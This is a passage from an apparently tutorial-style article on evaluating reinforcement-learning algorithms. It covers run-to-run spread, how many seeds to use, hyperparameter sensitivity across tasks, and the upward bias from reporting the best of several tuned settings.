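TD-MPC varied least among the control algorithms, and it reached its scores in 500,000 steps, a twentieth of the number PPO used. TD-MPC2 had a slightly higher median but a wider spread. On Atari, Rainbow's 5th percentile was well above DQN's 95th, so even a poor Rainbow agent typically beat a good DQN agent. But Rainbow's runs varied almost as much as DQN's. In the last 500,000 of 50 million steps, the spread was 23.6% for DQN and 20.8% for Rainbow.

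The last column covers only 21 of the 48 control tasks. Tanaka and Mahmood left out every task on which at least one algorithm's 95th percentile was below 200 out of 1,000, because runs that all fail look very consistent. A low spread is therefore a good sign only when the median is also decent. Over all 48 tasks, the gap between PPO's 5th and 95th percentiles averages only 14.5%, half the figure in the table. Even TD-MPC's 95th percentile was below 200 on 17 of the 48 tasks.

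For the same reason, they use two ratios to test a change to an algorithm. One divides the modified algorithm's spread by the original's, and the other divides the original's median by the modified one's. An ideal change brings both below 1. Adding normalisation layers, which keep the signals inside a neural network at a steady scale, narrowed PPO's spread or raised its median. In SAC, the same change mostly left the spread unchanged or widened it. The runs used default hyperparameters, so the finding may not hold for tuned versions.

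Tanaka and Mahmood's rule of thumb is that a spread of 5% is reasonable, because that was the highest in their supervised learning experiments, where networks learn from fixed sets of labelled data. Even TD-MPC had a spread of 12%.

### Percentiles or tolerance intervals

Patterson and colleagues recommend tolerance intervals, and Tanaka and Mahmood argue for plain percentiles. Both reject the standard error as a measure of spread. They disagree about whether a band should describe the runs in the experiment or predict future runs.

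Patterson and colleagues want to predict how runs outside the sample will perform. The 5th percentile of a small sample is a poor estimate of the 5th percentile of all possible runs, and a tolerance interval compensates by being wider. Tanaka and Mahmood answer that this correction is one more thing readers have to understand, and that it shrinks as the number of runs grows. Sample percentiles also converge on the true ones with more runs.

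At 100 runs, the choice between a percentile interval and a tolerance interval makes a modest difference. The 5th percentile is roughly the fifth-lowest run, while a tolerance interval for 90% of runs with 95% confidence begins at about the second- or third-lowest. The difference is large with five runs, whose range from lowest to highest contains, on average, only 67% of future runs. With ten runs, the range contains 82%. A reader who takes such a range for the middle 90% will expect too little variation. Even with so few runs, percentiles may still describe the spread of the observed runs more faithfully than the standard deviation does, as Tanaka and Mahmood say.

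Plain percentiles are also unreliable when failures are about as rare as the percentile itself. If an algorithm fails 5% of the time, the fifth-lowest of 100 runs is a failure in about 56% of experiments. Two laboratories could therefore each do 100 runs of the same program and get very different IPR-90s. A tolerance interval that starts at the second- or third-lowest run would usually include a failure.

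Tanaka and Mahmood admit that their choice of 90% has no theoretical basis and that accuracy depends on having enough runs. They say the method is less suitable when each run takes a lot of computing, and they recommend using it alongside other statistics. The method's main advantage is simplicity. A paper with 46 runs or more can report a tolerance interval, and probably should if it makes claims about reliability. With fewer runs, no distribution-free interval offers that guarantee for 90% of runs, and the most informative plot shows every run.

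### Highlighting whole runs

A mean curve can have a shape that no single run has. Suppose ten agents each jump from a score of 0 to 100, the first at 100,000 steps, the second at 200,000, and so on up to a million. The mean rises by 10 points every 100,000 steps and reaches 50 halfway through, although no agent improves gradually or ever scores 50.

Bands computed separately at each training step can hide failures in individual runs, even when they use percentiles. If 40 agents each score 100 except during one collapse, and no two collapses overlap, then at most one agent (2.5%) is down at any step. A band from the 5th to the 95th percentile stays flat at 100 throughout training, although every agent collapsed.

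Patterson and colleagues plot the whole learning curve of a median agent, the run that ranks in the middle when runs are ordered by their average return over training. In their Mountain Car experiment, this curve fluctuated much more than the mean curve, which they note is common.

Tanaka and Mahmood extend the idea to the extremes with run-wise percentile highlighting. The experimenter ranks the runs by performance and draws the 5th, 50th and 95th percentile runs as bold curves, with the 5th and 95th dotted. All the other runs appear as faint lines. Because episodes end at different times in different runs, the program first bins each run into the same 100 intervals. With 40 collapsing agents, every curve would show its own collapse if the intervals were short enough.

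The main alternative is the functional boxplot. It ranks curves by how central they are, meaning how much of the time each one lies between pairs of the others, and shades the area that the most central half covers. Tanaka and Mahmood object that the shaded band again combines different runs at different steps, and that readers need to understand the ranking to interpret it.

The paper's own results show the advantage of plotting whole runs. On walker-stand, where a two-legged figure has to stay upright, the highlighted PPO runs ranged from about 200 to 900. On a balancing task with sparse rewards, the 5th-percentile curve for TD-MPC2 showed a failure that was not visible in the standard-error band.

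The ranking still depends on one average per run, so an agent that collapsed and one that learned slowly can rank equally, and either might become the "5th percentile" curve. The faint lines are useful because they show this difference, and with five or ten runs the author can draw all of them at full strength.

### How many runs

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, calculate the number of runs before the main experiment. A comparison of two algorithms can produce a false positive (a difference that does not exist) or a false negative (a real difference that goes undetected). Researchers usually fix the risk of a false positive at a nominal 5%, and more runs reduce the risk of a false negative.

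They got a false positive by comparing two groups of five runs of the same code on HalfCheetah. The code implemented DDPG, an algorithm for continuous control that learns a single action for each situation. They measured performance over the last 100 test episodes. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, gave p = 0.031, and the bootstrap interval for the difference ran from 259 to 1,564 points, so both methods wrongly indicated that one group was better.

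Henderson and colleagues' single split could not show how often two groups of runs from the same algorithm look significantly different. To find out, Colas and colleagues repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of one algorithm. A test at the 5% level should find a difference in about 5% of such draws. With five runs per group, the bootstrap found one in about 10% of draws, and Welch's test in slightly more than 5%.

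The false-negative calculation needs a guess at the size of the difference and at the spread of each algorithm. Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG that explore in different ways. A pilot of five runs each gave means of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The calculation runs as follows:

1. The difference between the means is 1,382.
2. Its standard error with five runs each is √(1,341²/5 + 990²/5), or about 745.
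3. The difference is therefore 1.85 standard errors, while a one-sided test at the 5% level requires about 1.9.
4. A true difference of this size would fall short of that threshold about half the time. Colas and colleagues put the chance of missing it at 51%.

With ten runs each, the standard error falls to about 527, the difference becomes 2.6 standard errors, and the chance of missing it drops to 19%. In the actual ten-run experiment, both tests found a significant difference. The calculated chances assume a one-sided test, where the experimenter knew in advance which algorithm should win. With a two-sided test and five runs, the chance of missing the difference is about two thirds.

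A pilot of five runs often underestimates the spread, which can make the calculated number of runs too low. In an example by Colas and colleagues, the true spread required 17 runs per algorithm, but a pilot that underestimated it by 40% would have led to only 7. The observed difference between the algorithms is just as uncertain, and if the pilot overestimates it, the planned experiment will also be too small. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot and more runs in the main experiment than the calculation gives.

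Colas and colleagues also prefer Welch's test to the bootstrap and advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs. Patterson and colleagues make the bootstrap their default because it does not assume a bell curve, but they also found that it needed about 20 runs on PuddleWorld, which is close to Colas and colleagues' threshold. With five runs, neither method is safe, because the bootstrap cannot represent outcomes missing from the sample and five points are too few to check the assumption behind Welch's test.

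The number of runs needed varies greatly between tasks and algorithms. Henderson and colleagues computed bootstrap intervals from five runs. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, TRPO's mean return was 2,965, with an interval from 2,854 to 3,076. DDPG's was 1,632, with an interval from 607 to 2,370. They concluded that no single number of runs suits every experiment. To judge whether they had enough, they scaled the results up by, for example, 25% and checked how often resampled experiments detected the increase. TRPO on Hopper needed no more runs, but less stable combinations of algorithm and task did.

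Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) directly measured the effect of adding runs in *CRAX*, a set of simulated tasks in which agents must earn reward while keeping a separate safety cost low. The simulation runs on a graphics processor, so training PPO for 500 million steps on one of the tasks takes 13 minutes. The researchers trained eight algorithms on eight tasks with 20 seeds each. They expressed the half-width of the 95% confidence interval as a percentage of the mean, averaged over algorithms and over reward and cost.

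| Runs | Average half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% of the mean |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 22% |

Beyond five runs, the interval narrowed only slowly, and the researchers chose ten for their main results. Going from five to ten is still worthwhile, because by Student's formula it narrows an interval by about 42% if the spread stays the same. At ten runs, two of the tasks had intervals of about 5% of the mean, and three others were still at around 30%. On the hardest tasks the interval stayed near 30% even with 20 runs, because agents occasionally failed to learn anything useful. These percentages also become very large when the mean is close to zero, which can happen with safety costs, so the averages may overstate the uncertainty in reward.

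On two tasks, Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20. The first three runs had similar results by chance, and the next 17 varied much more. An experimenter who adds runs only when the interval looks wide would have stopped at three on both tasks, so fixing the number of runs before seeing any results is safer.

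## Showing performance across parameter settings

A hundred runs of one fully specified algorithm show its performance at only one parameter setting. To learn how performance depends on the setting, an experimenter has to repeat the runs at other settings. The results can be plotted as a curve when one hyperparameter varies and as a two-dimensional map when two do. With a dozen hyperparameters or many tasks, one plot can't show all the results, so the author has to choose a summary.

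### A curve for one hyperparameter

To make a sensitivity curve, the experimenter picks a range of values for one hyperparameter, trains several runs at each value, and summarizes each run as a single number, such as its average return over training. The curve plots the mean of those numbers at each value. The other hyperparameters usually stay fixed.

Step sizes are best spaced by a constant factor, because doubling a small step size matters about as much as doubling a large one. In *Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning for Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) used eight step sizes for their neural-network agents, the powers of two from 2⁻¹² (about 0.00024) to 2⁻⁵ (about 0.03). Eight equally spaced values over the same range would include none between 0.00024 and 0.0047, whereas the powers of two include four. Discount factors near 1 also need uneven spacing,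 because 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 make an agent look roughly 10, 100 and 1,000 steps ahead.

Algorithms A and B from the first section had scores at only three step sizes. The table below adds possible scores at other step sizes, with one set for A and two for B. Both sets for B are consistent with its three known scores of 30, 95 and 20.

| Step size | 2⁻¹² | 2⁻¹¹ | 2⁻¹⁰ | 2⁻⁹ | 2⁻⁸ | 2⁻⁷ | 2⁻⁶ | 2⁻⁵ | 2⁻⁴ |
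|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 86 | 88 | 89 | 90 | 89 | 88 | 87 | 84 |
| B, broad peak | 30 | 88 | 93 | 94 | 95 | 94 | 92 | 85 | 20 |
| B, sharp peak | 30 | 32 | 38 | 60 | 95 | 58 | 35 | 25 | 20 |

With the broad peak, a user could choose a step size up to eight times larger or smaller than B's best and still score at least 85. With the sharp peak, missing the best step size by a factor of two lowers the score by at least 35 points. The broad peak looks like an upside-down U and the sharp peak like an upside-down V. If the plot shows a quantity to be minimized, such as the number of steps to the goal, the U and V are upright.

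Sometimes the best parameter value lies at the end of the tested range. The curve then shows only one side of the peak, so readers can't tell how high or wide the peak is. In their guide to experiments, Patterson and colleagues check for this after the first sweep and extend the range if necessary before starting the main experiment.

Large studies can have the same problem. Adkins and colleagues list one PPO setting for each of five simulated robots, apparently the best they found. For three of the robots, that setting uses a λ of 0.9, the highest value they tried. This parameter controls how far PPO relies on long-run returns instead of its own estimates. A common default is 0.95, so the best value may lie outside their range.

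### Runs at each value

An experimenter needs enough runs at every parameter value, not only the best one. The 2024 benchmark paper by Patterson and colleagues includes 250 runs of DQN with a popular software library's default setting on Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. About 70% of the runs scored around 20 and the other 30% around 250.

The mean of that mixture is 89, but the mean of three runs is about 20 in 34% of experiments, 97 in 44%, 173 in 19% and 250 in 3%. If two neighbouring parameter values both had this distribution, their three-run means would differ by more than 75 points about two times in three. A curve drawn from such data would have peaks and valleys produced entirely by chance.

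To measure the consequences for comparisons, the same paper simulates 10,000 papers that each tune four algorithms on one task and rank them. With three runs per setting, the simulated papers got the ranking wrong 47% of the time on Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-link arm, and 7% of the time on Cartpole. With 30 runs, the error rates fell to 22% and 0%, and Acrobot needed 100 runs to reach 1%.

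Even an accurate mean can hide how the distribution of runs changes with the parameter. On Cartpole, DQN's best runs peaked at a step size of 2⁻¹⁰, its average at 2⁻⁹, and its worst runs at 2⁻⁷. On PuddleWorld, runs clustered around −600 and −200 at every step size, and smaller step sizes made the good runs more common but no better. The mean therefore rises from −400 when half the runs are good to −300 when three quarters are, although no run scores near either value. Plotting each run as a dot above its step size would show this.

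### A map for two hyperparameters

A sensitivity curve shows how performance changes with one hyperparameter while the others stay fixed, and its shape can depend on the values of those others. The table below gives invented mean scores for each combination of four step sizes and four batch sizes. A batch is the set of experiences the agent learns from in one update. A heat map shows the same table with colours in place of numbers.

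| Batch size | Step size 2⁻¹² | 2⁻¹⁰ | 2⁻⁸ | 2⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 90 | 72 | 35 | 10 |
| 64 | 74 | 91 | 70 | 30 |
| 128 | 45 | 75 | 92 | 68 |
| 256 | 20 | 48 | 73 | 90 |

At a level of 85, the performance region consists of the four settings on the diagonal. Fixing the batch size at 64 gives a curve with a sharp peak at a step size of 2⁻¹⁰. Fixing it at 256 moves the peak to 2⁻⁶, which is 16 times as large. Retuning the batch size at every step size gives an almost flat line between 90 and 92. All three curves are correct, so the caption has to explain how the author set the other hyperparameters.

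The region covers a quarter of this map, but that share depends on the map's borders. Adding two columns of step sizes that all miss the chosen level would cut the share to a sixth. The region also touches two corners, so it probably continues beyond them. Noise matters most for settings near the level, where a few lucky runs can move a setting into the region. A cautious author counts a setting only if the lower end of its confidence interval is above the level.

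Full grids soon become too large to run. An 8-by-8 map with 20 runs per setting takes 1,280 runs, and a grid with just two values for each of 13 hyperparameters has 8,192 settings. Researchers who study many hyperparameters therefore spread fewer settings evenly through the whole space and fit a surface to the results.

Mohan, Benjamins and colleagues (2023), in *AutoRL Hyperparameter Landscapes*, fitted two kinds of surface to 128 settings. One passes through every measured point and the other smooths over them to show broader patterns, so some of the smoothness in a published map can come from the fitting method. On settings left out of the fit, the smoothed surface's mean squared error was below 0.07 for DQN and PPO but between 0.5 and 2.9 for SAC, so the SAC maps are the least reliable.

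### Are the regions well behaved?

A user can find a single, smooth region of good performance by trying a few values and moving towards the better ones, but if there are several separate peaks, this search can end on a poor one. Published studies describe both kinds of landscape, but they used different study designs.

*Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* swept 7 to 11 hyperparameters each for SAC, DQN and PPO, with five seeds per setting. Scores mostly fell gradually on either side of the best value, and settings that did well early in training usually stayed ahead. On each task, one or two hyperparameters accounted for most of the variation, but which ones differed by task. For PPO, they were the learning rate on Acrobot, the clip range (which limits how much one update can change the agent's behaviour) on Pendulum, and λ on small grid mazes. However, some seeds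 at mediocre settings beat the best seeds at better ones.

To build *ARLBench*, a test bed for automatic tuning methods, Becktepe, Dierkes and colleagues (2024) trained PPO on 21 tasks, DQN on 13 and SAC on 8, with 256 settings per task and ten seeds per setting. They varied 10 to 13 hyperparameters at once. Some performance maps had a single peak and little interaction between hyperparameters, while others had several peaks. For DQN on Cartpole, high returns appeared right next to near failures. On most tasks, performance varied widely across settings, with more settings towards the low end of the scale.

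These two results conflict less than they seem to, because a sweep of one hyperparameter over a few values cannot reveal a second peak that appears only when other hyperparameters change. Becktepe and colleagues also found that only two to four hyperparameters mattered much for most pairs of algorithm and task, which fits the earlier finding.

Some of the roughness may also come from noise. If DQN's runs on Cartpole vary as much as in the 250-run experiment, the mean of ten runs has a standard error of about 33 points, so two equally good settings could easily differ by 50. A gap of several hundred points between neighbours is unlikely to be noise alone. Neighbours on a two-dimensional map may also differ in hyperparameters that the map doesn't show, which could add to the roughness.

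### A region that moves during training

Mohan and colleagues tested whether the region of good hyperparameter settings moves during training. They trained DQN on Cartpole, SAC on Hopper and PPO on a two-legged walker, varying three hyperparameters with five seeds per setting. They split training into three or four phases. After each phase, they picked the agent whose setting led to the best final performance and started every setting in the next phase from a saved copy of that agent.

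The landscapes changed from phase to phase. By the last phase, DQN did best in a narrow range of discount factors around 0.984, while the learning rate made little difference. SAC's good discount factors stayed above about 0.984 in every phase, but its range of good learning rates widened. PPO had one good region, which moved between phases.

This may be compatible with the finding that settings keep their order during training, because the two experiments measure different things. The earlier sweeps trained each agent from scratch with one setting throughout, so a setting that led to fast learning had a lasting advantage. The phased design starts every setting from the same strong agent to compare which would be best to switch to. A large step size could be best early in training but severely degrade a strong agent's performance.

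A paper that reports fixed settings needs the first kind of map, while one that proposes changing hyperparameters during training needs the second. Both need to state the training length. The evidence for movement is thin because it comes from only three algorithms, each tested on a different task.

So far, the evidence that users can exploit the movement is not encouraging. ARLBench tests population-based training, which changes hyperparameters during a run by copying and altering the most successful agents. With a budget of 32 full training runs, it did no better overall than methods that keep hyperparameters fixed during a run, though a larger budget might change that.

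Mohan and colleagues also use "multimodal", but for the returns at a single setting rather than for several peaks across settings. In the last phase, they classed about 60% of the settings for DQN and SAC and 80% for PPO as multimodal. Their text gives 49% for DQN, but their table lists that figure under SAC's first phase. With only five seeds per setting, one or two failed runs may be enough to create a second cluster of returns.

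### Whether good settings carry over to other tasks

A performance region measured on one task is useful for other tasks only if it stays in roughly the same place. Obando-Ceron and colleagues' Atari study is relevant to transfer between games as well as between training lengths. Becktepe and colleagues cite it as evidence that settings mostly do not transfer across environments. They also cite the cross-environment benchmark paper, which shows how transfer fails with DQN on six small tasks.

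No step size worked consistently for DQN across most of the six tasks. On Acrobot, Cartpole and Mountain Car, DQN did well over a wide range of step sizes, so testing only these three commonly used tasks could make the step size seem hardly to matter. PuddleWorld also had a wide range of good step sizes, but it barely overlapped with Cartpole's. On Lunar Lander, DQN was sensitive to the step size.

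Averaging sensitivity curves over tasks can hide that different tasks need different parameter settings. If two tasks have broad peaks at opposite ends of the parameter range, the average curve is flat and mediocre, and looks like that of an algorithm that doesn't need tuning. Plotting a faint curve for each task behind the average shows the separate peaks.

Some hyperparameter values carry over between tasks better than others. In Adkins and colleagues' list of PPO settings, the step size for the part of the agent that chooses actions is 0.0001 on four of the five robots, while the entropy coefficient, which weights random exploration, ranges from 0.001 to 0.1.

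### Drawing settings at random

In *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020) ask for "complete" algorithms, which come with a rule for setting their own hyperparameters, so nobody has to choose a setting. In the experiments, the rule was usually a random draw from fixed ranges. Every run used a new seed and a new draw, so the spread of results reflects both the variation between seeds and the difficulty of tuning.

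One study ran each of 11 algorithms 10,000 times on each of 15 small tasks, 1.65 million runs in total. For each task, it sorts an algorithm's runs by return and plots the return against the share of runs at or below it. The left end of the curve shows the failures, the height at 0.5 is the median, and the right end shows what a well-chosen setting can achieve. All the algorithms came close to the best possible performance at the right end, but they differed in how often a randomly drawn setting worked well and how often it made learning collapse.

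One way to combine results across tasks is to replace each return with the share of a reference algorithm's runs that did no better. The weights on tasks and reference algorithms then come from solving a game in which one player picks an algorithm and an opponent picks the least favourable task and reference. This keeps an algorithm from scoring higher just because the benchmark contains many tasks that suit it.

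Versions of the older methods Sarsa(λ) and Q(λ) that adjust their own step sizes scored 0.46 and 0.44 on this measure. No other algorithm scored above 0.16. PPO came last with 0.05, but the confidence intervals did not distinguish the remaining nine algorithms from one another.

Jordan and colleagues support their approach with an extreme case in which an algorithm treats everything the agent needs to know as hyperparameters. All the learning would then happen during tuning, and the tuned score would be perfect. Ordinary tuning also gives the agent knowledge about the task, though to a lesser degree. A tuned score therefore shows what an algorithm can achieve, while the distribution of scores over randomly drawn hyperparameter settings shows what it is likely to achieve. Researchers who tune already have much of the data for this distribution.

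The result can depend on the chosen ranges, which is the weak point of this method. Over all nine step sizes in the table, A averages 87 and B with the broad peak averages 77. Without the smallest and largest step sizes, A averages 88 and B averages 92, so B ranks first instead of A.

Jordan and colleagues would answer that the range of settings is part of the algorithm's definition, and that someone who learns how to narrow it has improved the algorithm. That is reasonable if the author fixed the range using other tasks, but not if the author chose it after seeing the reported scores. Adkins and colleagues object that nobody tunes by picking a setting at random.

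The method also needs many runs. Jordan and colleagues recommend 1,000 to 10,000 per algorithm and task for comparisons of this size. This was feasible for them because their tasks were small and their code was fast. The approach is impractical for full-length Atari runs, though a random sample of a few dozen settings would still be more informative than a single tuned score.

### The price of sharing one setting

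Practitioners usually tune their algorithms, so Adkins and colleagues measure how much an algorithm's score depends on tuning it separately for each task.

Scores have to be comparable first. For each task, they pool the results of all algorithms and settings and find the 5th and 95th percentiles, P₅ and P₉₅. The normalised score of an algorithm at one setting is

(mean performance − P₅) / (P₉₅ − P₅),

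where performance is the average return over training. If the percentiles are 200 and 2,200 on one task and 5 and 35 on another, mean returns of 1,700 and 27.5 both become 0.75. Exceptional settings can score above 1 or below 0. Adkins and colleagues prefer percentiles to the minimum and maximum because those vary more from one experiment to the next.

The sensitivity of an algorithm is then

(mean over tasks of the best score on each task) − (best mean score over tasks at any one setting).

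Three settings and two tasks are enough to work through it.

| Setting | Task 1 | Task 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 |

Tuning separately for each task gives 0.9 on both, using setting 1 for the first and setting 3 for the second. The best mean with a shared setting is 0.6, so the sensitivity is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Settings 2 and 3 both reach that mean, but setting 2 is safer because it does reasonably well on both tasks.

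Sensitivity in this sense differs from the width of a performance region. If B's performance peaked sharply at 2⁻⁸ on every task, its sensitivity would be zero, because one setting would be best everywhere. Yet a user who missed that setting by a factor of two would do badly. A sensitivity curve for each task would show how narrow the peak is.

### The performance-sensitivity plane

Adkins and colleagues plot each algorithm's score when tuned on each task against its sensitivity. They put a reference algorithm at the centre and describe five regions around it. The numbers below are invented.

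| Position | Tuned score | Sensitivity | Best shared-setting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Region 1: better and less sensitive | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Region 2: performance rises more than sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Region 3: sensitivity falls more than performance | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Region 4: sensitivity rises more than performance | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
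| Region 5: worse and more sensitive | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The last column follows from the formula, since the tuned score minus the sensitivity is the best shared-setting score. The same formula explains the diagonal line through the centre of the plane. Algorithms above the line (regions 1 to 3) score higher than the reference when one setting has to serve all tasks, and those below it score lower. An algorithm in region 4 therefore scores higher than the reference if users tune for each task, but lower if they can't. A paper that reported only tuned scores would present it as an improvement and leave out its lower shared-setting score.

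Adkins and colleagues used the plane to study six changes to PPO that rescale some quantity during learning. Three rescale the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour in that situation. Two rescale the agent's observations, and one compresses the returns that the agent learns to predict.

One study tested seven versions of PPO with five values for each of four hyperparameters, which gives 625 settings per version. It ran each setting 200 times on each of five simulated robots, for a total of about 4.4 million runs of 3 million steps each. The runs took the equivalent of about 4.5 years on a single graphics processor.

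None of the six changes fell in region 1. All three ways of rescaling the advantage raised both the tuned score and the sensitivity. The standard method, which subtracts the mean of each small batch and divides by its standard deviation, fell in region 2. The other two, which divide by the gap between high and low percentiles of recent returns, fell in region 4. Compressing the predicted returns lowered performance and may have increased sensitivity. Rescaling observations may have reduced sensitivity slightly, but the confidence intervals were too wide to tell.

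The positions mostly stayed the same when the researchers left out any one of the robots. But the five tasks are fairly similar, and compressing returns might help more where reward sizes differ more widely. The measure also depends on the grid of settings and the mix of tasks. Adding easy tasks on which every setting does well could make an algorithm look less sensitive, though the normalisation partly counteracts this.

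Averaging only over runs that did not diverge may make unstable settings look better than they are. Adkins and colleagues dropped settings at which an algorithm diverged in more than 10% of runs, and averaged the others this way. A setting that diverges in 9% of runs therefore gets the same score as one that never diverges, if the remaining runs are equally good.

### How many hyperparameters need tuning

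Two algorithms can have the same sensitivity even if one needs only one hyperparameter tuned per task and the other needs a dozen. Adkins and colleagues therefore also measure effective hyperparameter dimensionality. This is the smallest number of hyperparameters a user has to tune per task to reach 95% of the fully tuned score, with the rest kept at their values in the best shared setting.

If the fully tuned score is 0.9, for example, the target is 0.855. With four hyperparameters, the experimenter tries tuning each one alone, then each of the six pairs, and so on until some combination reaches the target. This takes no extra training if the experimenter has already run a full grid.

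For plain PPO, λ was the most useful hyperparameter to tune alone, and λ with the entropy coefficient was the best pair. For both versions with percentile rescaling, the critic's step size was the most useful to tune alone. Some variants gained almost nothing from tuning more than three hyperparameters, while others kept improving with each one added.

Both percentile versions were in region 4, but the one that puts a lower limit on the divisor scored higher when only a few hyperparameters were tuned. The plane does not show this difference, which would matter to someone with time to tune only one or two.

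### Steadier runs that need more tuning

Tanaka and Mahmood found that adding normalisation layers to PPO's networks narrowed the spread between runs or raised the median. This seems at odds with Adkins and colleagues' result, but the two studies made different changes and used different measures. Spread between runs compares seeds at one setting on one task, whereas sensitivity compares settings across tasks using mean scores, so its formula does not include the spread.

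One change can reduce the variation between runs and make an algorithm more sensitive to its parameter settings in the same experiment. Adkins and colleagues found that the standard way of rescaling the advantage raised PPO's sensitivity. For selected settings, it also lowered the standard deviation between runs from 71 to 31 on Hopper and from 9.4 to 3.3 on Swimmer, with little change on the other three robots.

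Suppose that, before the change, three settings score 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 on one task and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 on another. The tuned score is 0.7, the best shared score is 0.6 and the sensitivity is 0.1. After the change, the settings score 0.9, 0.65 and 0.35 on the first task and 0.35, 0.65 and 0.9 on the second. The tuned score rises to 0.9, the best shared score to 0.65 and the sensitivity to 0.25. This can happen even if runs at each setting have become twice as consistent, because the peaks are higher and steeper but still at different settings.

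It is less clear why the peaks would grow steeper. Rescaling makes the size of updates depend less on the size of the rewards, which could make runs more alike. It can also magnify noise when all actions look about equally good, because it then divides by a number close to zero. The lower limit on the divisor is meant to prevent this. Adkins and colleagues did not test either explanation.

Rescaling also doesn't always reduce variation between runs. On Swimmer, the version with the lower limit had a standard deviation of 24, compared with 9.4 for plain PPO.

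### The cross-environment benchmark

The 2024 benchmark paper, which also circulated as *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, drops tuning for each task and compares algorithms at their best shared setting. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run every setting on every task a few times, for example three.
2. Convert each score to the share of all pooled results on that task that it beats, so a score of 0.25 beats a quarter of them.
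3. Choose the setting with the highest average over tasks.
4. Run that one setting many more times on every task, and report these new results.

Averaging across tasks makes the small first step workable because three runs on each of six tasks give 18 runs per setting, compared with three when tuning on a single task. The compute-intensive last step involves only one setting per algorithm.

To test the benchmark, Patterson and colleagues ran two versions of DQN and two older methods 250 times at each of 48 or 72 settings on the six small tasks. They then drew 10,000 simulated experiments from the data, all of which ranked the four algorithms correctly overall. One such experiment takes about 1,760 hours of processor time. Tuning on each task with ten runs per setting takes about 2,200 hours, and it often ranked the algorithms wrongly on individual tasks. This comparison somewhat favors the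 benchmark, because an overall ranking is easier to get right than six separate ones. The benchmark's conclusions about individual tasks were also less consistent.

The DQN version trained with a squared error looked reliable when the researchers tuned it separately on each task. With one setting for all six tasks, it did worse than random play on Cliff World and Lunar Lander, because the setting with the best average achieved it at the expense of those two.

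The paper also tests a practice from Atari research that takes less compute, tuning on a few tasks and reporting results on all of them. With two randomly chosen tasks and three runs per setting, only about 40% of the simulated experiments ranked the algorithms correctly. With four tasks and 100 runs, the experiments could distinguish the two DQN versions but still not the two older methods. The six tasks in the study were quite different, and tuning on a subset could work better when the tasks are more alike.

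Patterson and colleagues then applied the benchmark to an old question about DDPG, which explores by adding noise to its actions. The original algorithm used Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, whose successive values are correlated, so the agent keeps acting in a similar direction for a while. Later researchers replaced it with independent Gaussian noise and reported no difference, but published no evidence.

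The new experiment covered 28 simulated control tasks. For each kind of noise, the researchers tried 36 settings with three runs per task, then ran the chosen setting 30 times on every task, for 840 runs. The average scores did not differ meaningfully, even at the extremes of the confidence intervals. Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise did better on 10 of the 28 tasks, and the gap was large only on Walker Run, where a two-legged figure has to run.

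The paper declares the debate over, and that conclusion holds for users who want one setting for all these tasks. Someone who tunes DDPG for a single task might still find that the noise matters. Patterson and colleagues note that the gap on Walker Run might come from a shared setting that sacrificed performance there to improve it elsewhere, and they would have to tune on Walker Run alone to find out.

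## How picking the best settings, runs or checkpoints inflates a result

To tune an algorithm on one task, a researcher trains it at many parameter settings, averages the runs at each, and keeps the setting with the highest average. Many papers then report that average as the algorithm's performance. It is usually too high, because the chosen setting usually came first partly through luck in its few runs.

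### The best of several noisy averages

Let μₕ be the true mean performance at setting h, and Mₕ the average of the few runs at that setting. Each Mₕ is correct on average. The highest of them is at least as large as any one of them, so its expected value is at least μₕ for every setting, including the best:

E[maxₕ Mₕ] ≥ maxₕ μₕ

The gap between the two sides is the maximisation bias. It is zero only if a truly best setting scores highest in every possible repeat of the experiment.

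The bias is easiest to calculate when all the settings are equally good. Suppose each has a true mean of 100 and its runs have a standard deviation of 10. The average of five runs then has a standard error of about 4.5. The highest of 10 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 100 is 2.51 above it. The best of 10 settings therefore appears about 7 points better than it is, on average, and the best of 100 about 11.

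| Runs per setting | Best of 2 settings | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +2.5 | +6.9 | +11.2 | +14.5 |
| 30 | +1.0 | +2.8 | +4.6 | +5.9 |
| 100 | +0.6 | +1.5 | +2.5 | +3.2 |

In any row, a researcher can raise the reported score just by trying more settings. Adding runs reduces the bias slowly, because it falls with the square root of the number of runs. The top row is realistic for much of the literature. Colas and colleagues point out that every deep reinforcement-learning paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer.

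Equal settings are one extreme. At the other, one setting is far better than the rest, so it is picked nearly every time and the bias almost disappears. Real searches fall in between, but the bias is still hard to avoid. Patterson and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments that each tuned three of DQN's hyperparameters on Mountain Car, and about 96% overstated the average performance of the best setting.

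### Fresh seeds for the winner

The standard remedy is two-stage tuning. The researcher picks a setting in a first round of runs, trains the agent again with that setting and new seeds, and reports only the new runs. Since the new runs did not affect the choice, their average is an unbiased estimate of how the chosen setting performs.

The average on fresh seeds is still a poor estimate of how the best setting performs, because the first round may have picked the wrong one. For example, if two settings have true means of 100 and 95, and each has a standard deviation of 10 and five runs, the worse setting wins the first round in about 21% of experiments. The winner's expected average is 100.8 in the first round and 98.9 on fresh seeds.

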